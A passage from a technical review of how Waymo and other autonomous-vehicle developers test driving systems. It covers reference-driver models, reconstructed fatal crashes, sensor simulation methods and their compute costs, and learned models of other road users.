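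For most scenarios, test staff acted out the encounter on a closed track and recorded it with the car's real sensors. Engineers could then change the other vehicle's speed or position in simulation to turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one. They built a scenario entirely on the computer when it was too dangerous to stage or needed something the track didn't have, such as a tram.

The final set for the two cities had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers sorted them into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other party. To pass, Waymo's system had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver in each group, across all the vehicle scenarios together, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists. A collision counted as a serious-injury event if its estimated chance of serious injury reached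 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Waymo's system met the standard. It could do worse than the reference driver in individual scenarios and still pass, but good results with cars could not offset bad results with cyclists.

A scenario that every driver would survive, or none would, can't separate good drivers from bad ones. The researchers therefore varied the reference driver's response time and checked whether its failure rate changed by a statistically significant amount in each group. If it didn't, they added scenarios. This check used only the reference driver's results, so they weren't choosing scenarios to suit Waymo's system.

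Kusano and colleagues don't claim to estimate a crash rate, because their scenarios aren't weighted by how often each occurs on real roads.

### How the reference driver reacts

Waymo's reference driver in these tests was NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, drowsy or looking away when danger appears, a standard no real person meets all the time.

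NIEON has no single reaction time, because people respond faster when a danger appears suddenly than when it develops gradually. Analysts mark when the surprising event begins and when the evidence of danger is complete, and call the interval the ramp-up time. The model then calculates:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Waymo's researchers estimated *a* and *b* from real crashes and near misses in which the drivers were watching the road. Lowering *a* makes the reference driver react faster and the test stricter. Waymo uses a lower *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles.

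Once NIEON responds, its deceleration increases by 30 m/s² per second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes just under 0.3 seconds. At 30 mph, with a response time of one second, it travels about 13 metres before it brakes and about 13 more before it stops. Responding a quarter of a second sooner would save more than three metres, which could easily determine whether it hits a pedestrian. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and they keep the best of the three outcomes. This makes the standard harder to beat because a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would end.

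However, the NIEON reference driver takes control only when the conflict begins, at whatever speed and position Waymo's system had already reached. This isolates the quality of the emergency response, but it can hide earlier mistakes. If Waymo's system approached a crossing too fast, NIEON would start at the same speed, so the system could compare well even though a careful human would have slowed down sooner.

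In 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also models how the driver's beliefs change as the situation develops and which manoeuvre the driver chooses. ReD can also slow down for a possible danger before an emergency begins.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that estimates distance and closing speed from how large the other vehicle looks and how quickly it seems to grow. The simulated driver can't detect very slow growth, so, like people, it may miss that a distant vehicle is slowly getting closer. It then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, at first favoring those that follow the rules of the road.

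At each step, the model calculates how badly its current plan suits the developing situation. The researchers call this surprise. When the total surprise over time crosses a threshold, the model abandons its plan and searches for a better one. The response time therefore comes from the simulated situation, and analysts don't have to mark when the danger starts and ends.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behavior in two scenarios, a lead car that brakes and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They tried the same settings on a third, in which a car fails to yield at an intersection. The model again came close to what people did in a driving simulator. This is better evidence than the fit to the first two, but there were only three scenarios, and the other vehicle never reacted to the driver. Waymo says ReD is fully automated and could run on thousands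 of scenarios. In the 2025 version, the researchers still specified the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario, although they thought a general version was feasible.

A driver model can also imitate people accurately and still be a poor safety standard. In an independent survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) warn that a car may match a weak reference driver and still be unsatisfactory. They recommend using data from skilled, experienced drivers in critical situations. One of the two reference drivers in the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping comes from emergency braking experiments with trained drivers, though both models brake but never swerve.

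### Rerunning fatal crashes

Waymo also tested its system in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. Chandler had 107 fatal collisions from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and the vehicles' data recorders, without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then excluded crashes involving unsuitable vehicles or roads, including roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72.

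*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which Waymo's system replaced the human drivers one at a time. In 52 simulations, it replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, and it avoided every collision. That result is less impressive because the system wasn't programmed to speed or run red lights, as some of those drivers had. In the other 39, it replaced the person who had to respond. It prevented 82% of those collisions and reduced the severity of another 10%. In the remaining three cases (8%), another vehicle hit it from behind.

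Many of these simulations never became emergencies. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) illustrates one in which a speeding car approaches a red light while Waymo's car has a green one. The system predicts that the other driver won't stop, and slows Waymo's car until the speeding car has passed.

The original drivers are a weak standard, because a sample of fatal crashes leaves out drivers who escaped similar danger. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared Waymo's system with NIEON instead. It excluded the three rear-end crashes and 20 cases that the system had resolved without urgent action. In the remaining 16 conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo's system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON by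 84%.

The gap in prevented collisions comes from two conflicts. If each had been equally likely to favor either driver, Waymo's system would have done better in both a quarter of the time. The injury results are somewhat stronger. In six conflicts, at least one of the two drivers crashed, and Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all six, which would happen by chance one time in 64. But all six involved someone turning left across the car's path in the same suburb, so they are poor evidence about other kinds of conflict or a dense city.

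The reconstructions add uncertainty. The researchers used a single version of each crash, even when the police evidence was consistent with several, and they mostly omitted surrounding traffic that could have blocked a swerve. They also didn't simulate sensor or computer failures. Because only humans drove in these crashes, the set can't include mistakes that only a computer would make.

### What Waymo left to the track and the road

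A simulated emergency stop is useful only if the real brakes perform as the simulator assumes, so Waymo measures hard braking on a closed track. Before each new driverless operation, it also repeats about 70 of the emergency scenarios on the track, using soft dummies and the same software. Engineers use test rigs and the track to check that the car can still stop safely if part of its steering, brakes or computing fails.

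Road driving remained necessary because it revealed situations that the engineers had missed. While preparing for San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by safety drivers and in which someone else had started the conflict. The scenario library had no match for 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the library didn't include. The engineers added the missing scenarios, but without road driving they might not have known that their library of thousands lacked them.

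Waymo then used staged exposure, releasing its system in steps and starting each step only when the evidence from the previous one met a set standard. In a new area, people first drive the cars. The system then drives with a safety driver present. Later it drives without one, starting with a few trips in a small area. In early 2020, the Arizona service gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and only 5% to 10% of them had nobody at the wheel. Engineers were on call at all hours and could restrict part or all of the fleet.

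The first 65,000 driverless miles could not prove the car was safe, because human drivers at the national rate would cause only about 0.05 reported injuries over that distance. Driving so few miles was useful mainly because it limited the harm if the forecast was wrong.

Other developers have used different stages. Tesla has used shadow mode, in which new software runs in a customer's car without controlling it while engineers compare its choices with the driver's. Shadow mode can cover very long distances cheaply, but it is only an open-loop test. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave its own employees rides on public roads before offering rides to the public. Employees can report faults in detail, though they may behave more predictably than ordinary passengers.

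Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, organized its decision around a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Its 2021 framework starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides this into claims about normal driving, faults, learning from experience, misuse and unavoidable events, and the trustworthiness of the company. This makes it easier to see which claim has too little evidence than in Waymo's 2020 account, which starts from test methods and leaves staff to combine the results. Trucks may also need a different mix of tests. Kusano and colleagues expect a highway truck programme to rely more on fully synthetic scenarios, because the movable dummies on test tracks can't reproduce every high-speed conflict.

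Gradual release is easiest for a company that runs its own fleet. Waymo points out that it can monitor its cars closely and fix or restrict them quickly, which is harder with vehicles sold to the public for use over a wide area.

### When simulation is strong enough evidence

These choices imply that a developer can rely on simulation most when the outcome depends on a few seconds of movement, measurable physics, and human reactions that researchers have recorded many times. The claim should also compare two drivers in the same situation rather than state an absolute crash rate. Simulation is therefore well suited to testing an emergency stop for a pedestrian, but poorly suited to testing a half-minute merge into dense traffic, where the result depends on a long series of small decisions by several people.

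Comparisons between drivers are safer claims because some simulation errors affect both drivers. If the simulated road has too much grip, Waymo's system and the reference driver, NIEON, both stop in too short a distance, but their ranking may still be right. Errors in the simulated sensor data don't cancel this way. Unrealistically clear images would help only Waymo's system, because NIEON gets its response time from a formula and doesn't use the car's sensors.

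Waymo estimates absolute collision rates when it simulates takeovers, but the frequency of each situation comes from millions of miles of real traffic, and the simulator supplies only the last few seconds of each one.

### Who chooses the test

A developer that picks the scenarios, builds the simulator and designs the reference driver could make its car look good, even without intending to. In 2020 Waymo said its specific scenarios and metrics were proprietary. Waymo also decides how fast the reference driver is, which sets the standard its system has to match.

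Virtual tests can also mislead by covering too little of driving. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that these tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and don't assess driving as a whole. In three of the 47 contacts in Waymo's own road data, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a Waymo car that had just stopped, perhaps in a way the person didn't expect. A car could pass every emergency test and still confuse people around it. Waymo separately checks whether its cars obey road rules and complete their trips, but neither check directly measures whether other people can predict what the car will do.

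Waymo can fairly reply that outside evidence limits its choices. Public crash records influence which scenarios it includes, an independent firm reconstructed the fatal crashes, and human data determine how the reference drivers react. Waymo has also released the research code behind ReD for non-commercial use, and is working with regulators and SAE International towards an agreed standard. Regulators already accept the idea of a human benchmark. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), both the European rules and the United Nations lane-keeping rules use human driving performance as their baseline.

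The code answers only part of the objection. Other researchers can use it to test whether the reference driver is too slow, but not whether Waymo's 13,000 scenarios represent San Francisco or whether its simulated sensors are too good. The later crash record is a more independent check, because Teoh and colleagues could analyze it without access to Waymo's simulator, but it exists only because the public had already shared the road with the cars. A regulator that wants independent evidence before release would have to choose some of the scenarios itself, and preferably the reference driver too.

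## Simulating what the sensors see, and what it costs

Unrealistic images can distort a comparison between a driving system and a reference driver, so developers care a great deal about sensor realism, or how closely simulated camera, lidar and radar data match what the real sensors would record. Developers can skip simulating the sensors, replay old recordings, draw the scene in a game engine, rebuild it from a recorded drive, or generate it with a neural network. The more realistic methods generally need more computing, and their mistakes are harder to spot.

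### Leaving the sensors out

The simplest option is to give the planning software a list of objects instead of sensor data. The simulator then doesn't have to draw anything, so one computer can run many tests at once. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker, puts such simulators in the lowest tier of visual realism. Its examples are Waymax and PufferDrive, which researchers mostly use for large-scale training.

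An object list is too accurate to stand in for real perception software, which might notice a pedestrian half a second late, place her a metre too far to the left, or miss her against a dark wall. Testers can add random errors to the list, but real errors cluster in low sun, heavy rain and crowded scenes, and one mistake often lasts for many images in a row. To imitate real errors properly, testers first have to measure how the perception software performs on real sensor data.

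Replayed recordings contain real images, including glare and raindrops, and cost almost nothing to produce, but they are no use once the car leaves its recorded path. The remaining methods are meant to supply images from new positions.

### Drawing the scene in a game engine

Conventional driving simulators include the commercial products CarMaker, VTD and DYNA4 and the open-source CARLA, which runs on the Unreal game engine, according to *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025). Artists build three-dimensional models of streets, vehicles and people, and the engine calculates what a camera would record from any position. For lidar, the simulator traces virtual rays and calculates the distance to the first surface each one hits. A physical model of the sensor then adds imperfections. CARLA's lidar model, for example, weakens the signal and removes some points. Radar is harder to simulate this way because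 its waves can bounce between vehicles and the road, producing echoes that appear to come from places where there is no object.

A game engine gives testers complete control. The car can go anywhere, and the simulator always has its exact distance from everything else. But the world it draws doesn't look much like the real one. *LiDARsim* (2020) attributes the large gap between such simulators and reality to handmade objects and simplified physics. It instead builds objects from recorded lidar data, casts rays at them, and uses a trained neural network to correct errors in the simulated physics.

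In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) studied which physical effects matter most to a driving system that uses lidar. Most of the team worked at Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks. They singled out motion blur, the reflectance of materials, and the exact shapes of other road users. Motion blur arises because a spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second to complete a sweep. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time, so a simulator that records the whole sweep from one spot puts many points in the wrong place.

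### Rebuilding a recorded street

Reconstruction starts from a real drive instead of an artist's model. *UniSim* (2023), also from Waabi, used eight-second recordings from San Francisco. It makes a rough three-dimensional model of the scene, calculates what the car's sensors would have recorded there, and keeps adjusting the model until the calculated data is close to the actual recording. UniSim stores the background and each moving vehicle separately, so testers can remove a car or put it in another lane.

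UniSim is a kind of neural radiance field (NeRF), in which a neural network supplies the opacity and appearance of any point in space. To calculate a pixel, the program follows a ray out from the camera and blends the points along it. If the points have opacities α₁, α₂ and so on, the weight of point i is:

wᵢ = αᵢ(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

A point's weight is its opacity multiplied by the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. Suppose a ray meets a faint smudge 10 metres away (opacity 0.1), a car at 20 metres (0.8) and a wall at 30 metres (1). Their weights are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.18, so the pixel mostly takes the car's color.

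UniSim uses the same weights to average the distances for lidar, which gives 20.8 metres in this example. The average can be badly wrong at the edge of a car, where it may fall in the empty space between the car and the wall. *SplatAD* (2024) instead reports the distance at which the ray has lost more than half its light, which is 20 metres here.

SplatAD uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs. It projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them with the same formula. It is much faster because it doesn't have to run a neural network at many points along every ray. On a standard set of recordings, SplatAD produced 121.5 million pixels per second, compared with 9.7 million for NeuRAD, the best earlier NeRF method in that test. It also accounts for the car's movement during each camera or lidar capture, and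 it predicts which laser pulses will never return.

### When the car leaves the recorded path

The recording car's cameras filmed the street from a single line of travel, so many three-dimensional models can reproduce the images equally well, including models with the wrong depth or with nothing behind a parked van. The errors become visible only when the simulated camera moves sideways. Objects then blur or double, and holes appear where the original cameras had no view.

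*SplatAD* measured how image quality changes away from the recorded path by shifting the car sideways and scoring how far the images differed from real ones. The score (lower is better) rose from 276 on the recorded path to 521 at two metres and 647 at three metres, a little less than the width of a typical traffic lane. NeuRAD's score rose from 377 to 629 over the same three metres, so SplatAD's advantage in quality had disappeared at that distance.

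Perception can degrade less than the images suggest. In the *UniSim* tests, a vehicle detector scored 40.9 out of 100 on real images, 40.2 on images reconstructed from the recorded path, and 37.0 on images reconstructed from two metres away. UniSim partly compensates for missing views by assuming that vehicles are symmetrical, so it can fill in a car's hidden side from the visible one, but this doesn't help with a pedestrian who was standing behind the car.

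Reconstruction therefore works better for testing hard braking than quick swerves. When a car brakes harder than the recorded one, the background remains reliable because the car reaches each place later but stays on the same line. A quick swerve takes the car off that line, so the images get worse during the most important part of the test.

### Generating the images

A generative world model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes look and change. It produces new video in response to the car's actions and doesn't need a recording of the street it simulates.

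*NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes a system in which the driving software first chooses a path. An ordinary simulator called AlpaSim then moves the car and the other road users. The OmniDreams software draws the new situation as a simple picture, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles. It turns this picture into realistic video, using a text description of the weather and light, a starting image, and the frames it has just generated. The driving software uses the video to choose its next path.

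The method can produce snowstorms, a mattress on a car roof, or a pedestrian whose limbs move naturally, which are all difficult to reconstruct. NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with its own reconstruction software, NuRec. The two were about equally realistic near the recorded path, but NuRec's score worsened sharply as the car moved away from it, while OmniDreams's score changed much less.

But the four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, just over half a second of video, and the car and the traffic have to follow fixed paths until the batch ends. At 30 mph a car travels about seven metres in that time, so this version is too coarse for testing emergency reactions.

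Quality also declines during a run, because each batch builds on images the model generated earlier. NVIDIA compared 20-second runs with real video on a scale where lower is better. Even after extra training to reduce the problem, the average score rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five. NVIDIA says quality remains decent after several minutes, but that is a judgement about appearance, and a driving system might respond to defects that a person would overlook.

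Generated video can be wrong even when it looks right. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) surveys 200 works on world models in driving and other fields. It explains that these models sample likely images instead of solving the physics of a scene. Objects may appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different visible effects at different times. Only 6 of the 163 implementations in the survey let a user query an object's state or physical properties while the model runs. Without that information, a tester has to judge from the video whether the car hit someone.

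For this reason, *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) rejects purely neural simulators for testing whole driving systems, since they can report collisions that didn't happen. It combines generated images with a physics simulator that determines which objects collided. AlpaSim does a similar job for OmniDreams. In both cases the simulator sets each object's position, but the generated video may still show a cyclist slightly outside the box the simulator is tracking.

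### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that creates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it could depict things that Waymo's cars had never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

Genie's videos are two-dimensional, while Waymo's cars also rely on lidar. Waymo trained the model further so that it could use what it had learned from video to generate three-dimensional lidar data for the company's own sensors. The camera and lidar data have to match. If the camera showed the elephant 20 metres away and the lidar placed it at 25, the perception software would receive conflicting data that might never occur on the road. The announcement doesn't explain how the training keeps the two consistent, and it doesn't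 mention radar.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the car's own driving, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the roads, traffic signals and other road users. They can also use words to request a change such as fog or nightfall, or an entirely invented scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into camera and lidar data. Waymo says this gives the most realistic and factual results because it starts from a real place.

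Some encounters last too long for the full model. Two cars negotiating a narrow street may need much more time than an emergency stop, and Waymo says longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable. It built a more efficient variant for them that it says dramatically reduces computing, but it doesn't say how the variant works or how much it saves. NVIDIA's OmniDreams shows two ways to make simulation more efficient. It refers back only to about the last second of video, so its memory use doesn't grow, and its developers trained it to produce each batch in two refinement steps instead of many.

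Waymo published examples of the model's output, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo also declined to say whether it had simulated stopped school buses or a mass power outage, both of which had caused its cars trouble in real cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). A spokeswoman said the model could simulate virtually any scene.

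Outsiders would find a simulated school bus easier to check than a simulated elephant. Waymo could compare simulated buses with its recordings of real ones, but it has few or no recordings of elephants on city streets. The same will usually be true of the rare scenes that make a world model most attractive.

Wayve, a British company, has also announced a world model, and Tesla has said that it built a similar simulator. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a model that generates seven camera views as well as lidar data. *ZYT-World* (2026) presents one for a production car with four fisheye cameras and three ordinary ones, and stresses that the output has to match the real cameras' geometry and timing before it can replace any road testing. Most generative world models still produce only images, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), although production vehicles routinely combine cameras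 with lidar and radar.

### What the computing and labor cost

The table shows how much graphics processor (GPU) time each second of simulated driving takes, calculated from published speeds. The chips, frame rates and image sizes differ between rows, so the figures show only the rough scale of the GPU time needed.

| System | Preparation | Cameras and frame rate | GPU time per simulated second |
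|---|---|---|---|
| *UniSim* | 1.67 hours per scene on one A5000 GPU | 1 camera, 10 frames a second | 8 seconds |
| *SplatAD* | 1 hour per scene on one A100 GPU | 1 camera, 10 frames a second | 0.2 seconds |
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, one GB300 GPU | Training on about 21,500 hours of driving | 1 camera, 30 frames a second | 0.4 seconds |
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, one GB300 GPU | Same | 4 cameras, 30 frames a second | 2.4 seconds |
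| *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, 16 GB300 GPUs | Same | 4 cameras, 30 frames a second | 4.5 seconds in total |

Reconstruction requires most of its computing before the first test. At one GPU-hour for each eight-second scene, an hour of recorded driving would take 450 GPU-hours to reconstruct, but testers could then rerun it with little further computing. A world model needs one very large training run and then more computing for every test. NVIDIA acknowledges that generation needs much more computing than reconstruction.

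Increasing speed can also reduce quality. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports 68 frames a second for one camera, using a fast component to convert the model's output into images. That component worsened the video score from 24.8 to 45.4 and made a separate program slightly worse at detecting vehicles. The report's best speed and best quality therefore come from different versions of the system. Running the four-camera version on 16 GPUs instead of one makes it nearly nine times faster but almost doubles the total computing for each simulated second.

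People do much of the remaining work. UniSim relied on human-drawn boxes around vehicles, and testing the planning software required maps of nine scenes. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* uses existing detailed city maps and automatic labels that staff inspect. Even a small project may need manual corrections, such as repositioning the boxes drawn around parked cars. These papers report computing time but not labor costs.

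Changing the sensors adds to the cost of simulation. A reconstruction can show the scene from a new camera position, but the images get worse the farther that position is from the original. NVIDIA suggests further training when the number or type of cameras changes. Waymo's model produces lidar data for Waymo's own hardware, so a new lidar would presumably require new training data and another check that the output is accurate.

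### Whether better images change the driving

Image quality matters to a test only if it changes what the car does. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Most of them therefore can't show whether improving the images also improved the test.

Some measures of image quality are misleading. In the *UniSim* experiments, a method called Instant-NGP beat an older one, FVS, on a pixel-by-pixel comparison with real images. But the vehicle detector scored only 22.6 on Instant-NGP's images and 36.9 on those from FVS. LPIPS, which compares images through a neural network, ranked the two methods in the same order as the detector. Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024) also found, in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, that LPIPS and a related measure, FID, were good indicators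 of how differently perception software treats real and simulated images. They also suggest training the perception software to tolerate the defects of simulated images, which in some cases improved its performance on real ones too.

Driving systems can plan about as well with good simulated sensor data as with real data when the car stays on the recorded path. *RealEngine* (2025) gave driving systems simulated camera images, lidar data or both, and their planning scores stayed within about 1% of those on real data. These tests were open-loop, so the systems' mistakes couldn't take the car to unfamiliar viewpoints.

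In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested a steering system while it controlled the car. They drove a research vehicle down a 450-metre residential street in Munich, rebuilt the street in CARLA, and ran the same steering system there with two kinds of image. With CARLA's own images, the car left the road or crashed in all three runs, after covering about a fifth of the route. With images from Gaussian splatting, it finished all three runs, as the real vehicle had, so the failures with CARLA's images were false alarms.

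There were only six simulated runs and three failed, so all three failures would fall on the CARLA side by chance one time in 20. The car held a fixed speed of 20 km/h and met no moving traffic. Even with the better images, it was outside the real vehicle's driving corridor in 67.3% of the measurements, by about half a metre on average. The better images were enough to get the car to the end of this street, but the test doesn't show how closely it would pass a parked car.

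*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026), developed at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, simulates driving without generating camera images. An end-to-end driving system turns its camera images into an internal description of the scene, then plans from that description. FlowSim predicts each description directly from the previous one and a list of what is around the car. Each step takes 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.13 for SplatAD. DreamForge, a world model from 2024, took 726 seconds to simulate four seconds ahead, partly because the GPU ran out of memory.

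The researchers compared the resulting plans with those the system made from real images. When the simulation ran half a second ahead, the plans differed by 0.53 metres on average with FlowSim and about 0.3 with either image method. At four seconds, the difference was 0.66 metres with FlowSim and 0.99 with DreamForge. With SplatAD, which doesn't predict ahead, the difference was 0.61 metres when the system's memory of earlier moments also came from simulated images. So for planning a few seconds ahead, skipping the images reduced accuracy little or not at all.

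FlowSim has a serious limitation as a safety test, though. It has learned what the perception stage normally produces, and it receives the list of objects that are present. If the real perception stage would fail to detect a person in an unusual costume, FlowSim might well output a normal description of a pedestrian. It also has to be retrained for every driving system, and perhaps for every major update.

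The largest of these experiments changed only the source of the images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports tests of four driving systems on 501 scenes, first with NuRec's images and then with OmniDreams'. The systems ranked in the same order both times by how often they crashed or left the road. A consistent ranking helps a developer choose between two versions of its software. But three of the four were the same system with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The comparison also used NuRec's reconstructions rather than real driving, and the researchers counted incidents only within four metres of the recorded path. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the larger departures from that path for which NVIDIA recommends a world model.

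### When sensor simulation is worth the price

Object lists are enough when a test concerns what the car does after it has recognized its surroundings. Testers can use them to check whether a separate planning module yields at a junction or leaves a safe gap, provided they include realistic perception errors. Object lists are also the practical choice when a statistical claim needs millions of runs.

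Full sensor simulation is worth using when the result depends on whether, or how soon, the car notices something. For example, if a child steps out from behind a van at dusk, detecting the child a quarter of a second later could turn a near miss into a collision. End-to-end systems need full sensor simulation for almost any closed-loop test, unless a method like FlowSim is accurate enough to support the claim. Reconstruction is the better choice while the car stays near a recorded path. Generated scenes are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out, because engineers can investigate a failure, but a pass is weak evidence until someone has checked the images.

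Generating sensor data for a limited set of scenarios is cheap. If Waymo's 13,000 emergency scenarios lasted 20 seconds each, generating four camera views at OmniDreams' speed would take about 175 GPU-hours, or less than $1,000 at $5 per GPU-hour. Generating the same views for the 275 million miles required by the zero-failure rule would take about 27 million GPU-hours and cost more than $130 million, not counting lidar or the computing for the driving software. A developer can avoid most of that expense by first running every scenario with object lists, then rendering only those in which a slightly later or less accurate detection would change the outcome.

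## Simulating other road users, and what it costs

A perfect camera image of a junction is of little use if the simulated drivers in it behave unlike real drivers. Behavior realism, meaning how closely simulated people and vehicles act and react like real ones, matters most in encounters longer than the few seconds that reaction models such as NIEON can cover. Developers have simulated these encounters with recordings, hand-written rules and models that learn from recorded driving.

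### Replayed traffic and hand-written rules

Replayed road users can't respond when the tested car departs from the recording. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that this makes people look much more aggressive than they are. They consider rule-based traffic too accommodating. The tested car therefore tends to seem less safe than it is in replay and safer than it is in rule-based traffic.

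A standard rule is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It calculates a car's acceleration from its own speed and the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap to the vehicle in front, and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. The term with v₀ stops the car from accelerating once it reaches its preferred speed. The last term slows it when s is small compared with the desired gap s*. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a following time T, and an extra allowance when the car is catching up, which depends on the driver's maximum acceleration a and comfortable braking b.

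Suppose a driver prefers 15 m/s and has s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². At 10 m/s, 20 metres behind a car at the same speed, the desired gap is 17 metres and the driver barely accelerates. If the car ahead is travelling at 5 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 31 metres and the driver brakes at 2.5 m/s². But if a robot car cuts in five metres ahead at 10 m/s, the formula gives braking of 16 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. Simulators can cap the braking, but the simulated driver still reacts instantly and is never distracted, so a reckless cut-in may look safe.

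Engineers can fit such models to recorded driving until the overall traffic flow looks realistic. IDM covers only how a car follows the one ahead, so engineers need another model for lane changes. Wang and colleagues warn that a well-fitted model can produce human-looking paths while the simulated car still interacts badly with the vehicles around it.

### Predicting the next movement

Most recent traffic models learn by imitation. Researchers train a neural network on recorded scenes to predict what each road user did next. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) explain in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that many of the best models borrow their method from language models.

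The researchers cut the recorded paths into short pieces and group similar pieces into a fixed vocabulary of movements, such as a gentle left turn at low speed. The network receives the map and everyone's movements so far. For each road user, it gives every movement in the vocabulary a probability. The simulator draws one movement per road user, updates the scene and repeats. Because the draw is random, a driver may yield in one run and go first in another.

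In SMART, a widely used model of this kind, each movement lasts half a second. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) note in *RLFTSim* that this may make simulated drivers slow to respond when a situation changes quickly.

Diffusion models start from random noise and refine the paths of all road users together. This produces varied traffic but usually takes more computation.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

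Waymo launched the Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to compare traffic models. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement, and simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo's *Sim Agents* requires the model driving Waymo's own car to be separate from the model for everyone else, so that a new version of the driving software could replace the car's model.

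Only one future really happened, so the scorers measure how probable the 32 simulated futures make it. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, they sort the simulated values into a histogram. They then look up the share p of simulated values in the bin where each real value falls, and combine the shares over the T moments of the recording:

m = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T]

Suppose a real car spent half its time in one speed bin and half in another. A model that put 25% of its values in each bin would score 0.25. A model that put 40% in one and 10% in the other would score 0.2, even though both models put half of their values in those two bins. The score therefore heavily penalizes a model for assigning a very low probability to something that really happened.

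The final realism score is a weighted average of these results. In the 2025 version, collisions and leaving the road each count for 25%. Distance to the nearest road user and time to collision count for 10% each. The remaining 30% covers speed, acceleration, turning, distance to the road edge and red lights.

Even 32 copies of the real recording would not score 1, because the car's changing speed spreads its values over several bins. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives logged driving a score of about 0.833 on the 2025 scale. The figure is approximate because it combines older results with the new weights and a perfect red-light score. Waymo has changed the calculation several times, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

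### How small errors compound

A model that imitates drivers accurately over one step can still drive badly over eight seconds. If a simulated driver drifts slightly towards the kerb, the network's next prediction becomes less reliable, because the recordings contain few drivers in that position. That prediction may take the car closer still, and after several such steps the car may be on the pavement.

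Montali and colleagues saw this in Waymo's motion predictor, Wayformer, which was trained in open loop on recordings. Its score on the 2023 scale fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second instead of twice, because its errors had more chances to compound.

*SceneDiffuser* (2024) reports a similar test of one diffusion model. When the model generated all eight seconds at once, it scored 0.730 on the 2024 scale, but the traffic couldn't react to anything. Replanning from scratch ten times a second reduced the score to 0.492. Keeping the previous plan and refining it at each step instead raised the score to 0.673 and cut the number of network evaluations in a run from 1,280 to 96.

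Researchers have therefore started to train traffic models in closed loop. In a method called CAT-K, the model drives through a scene, and at each step the training program picks, from the model's most likely movements, the one that stays closest to the recording. The model thus learns to recover from small errors. Other teams add reinforcement learning, in which the model drives whole scenes and receives a reward based on the realism score.

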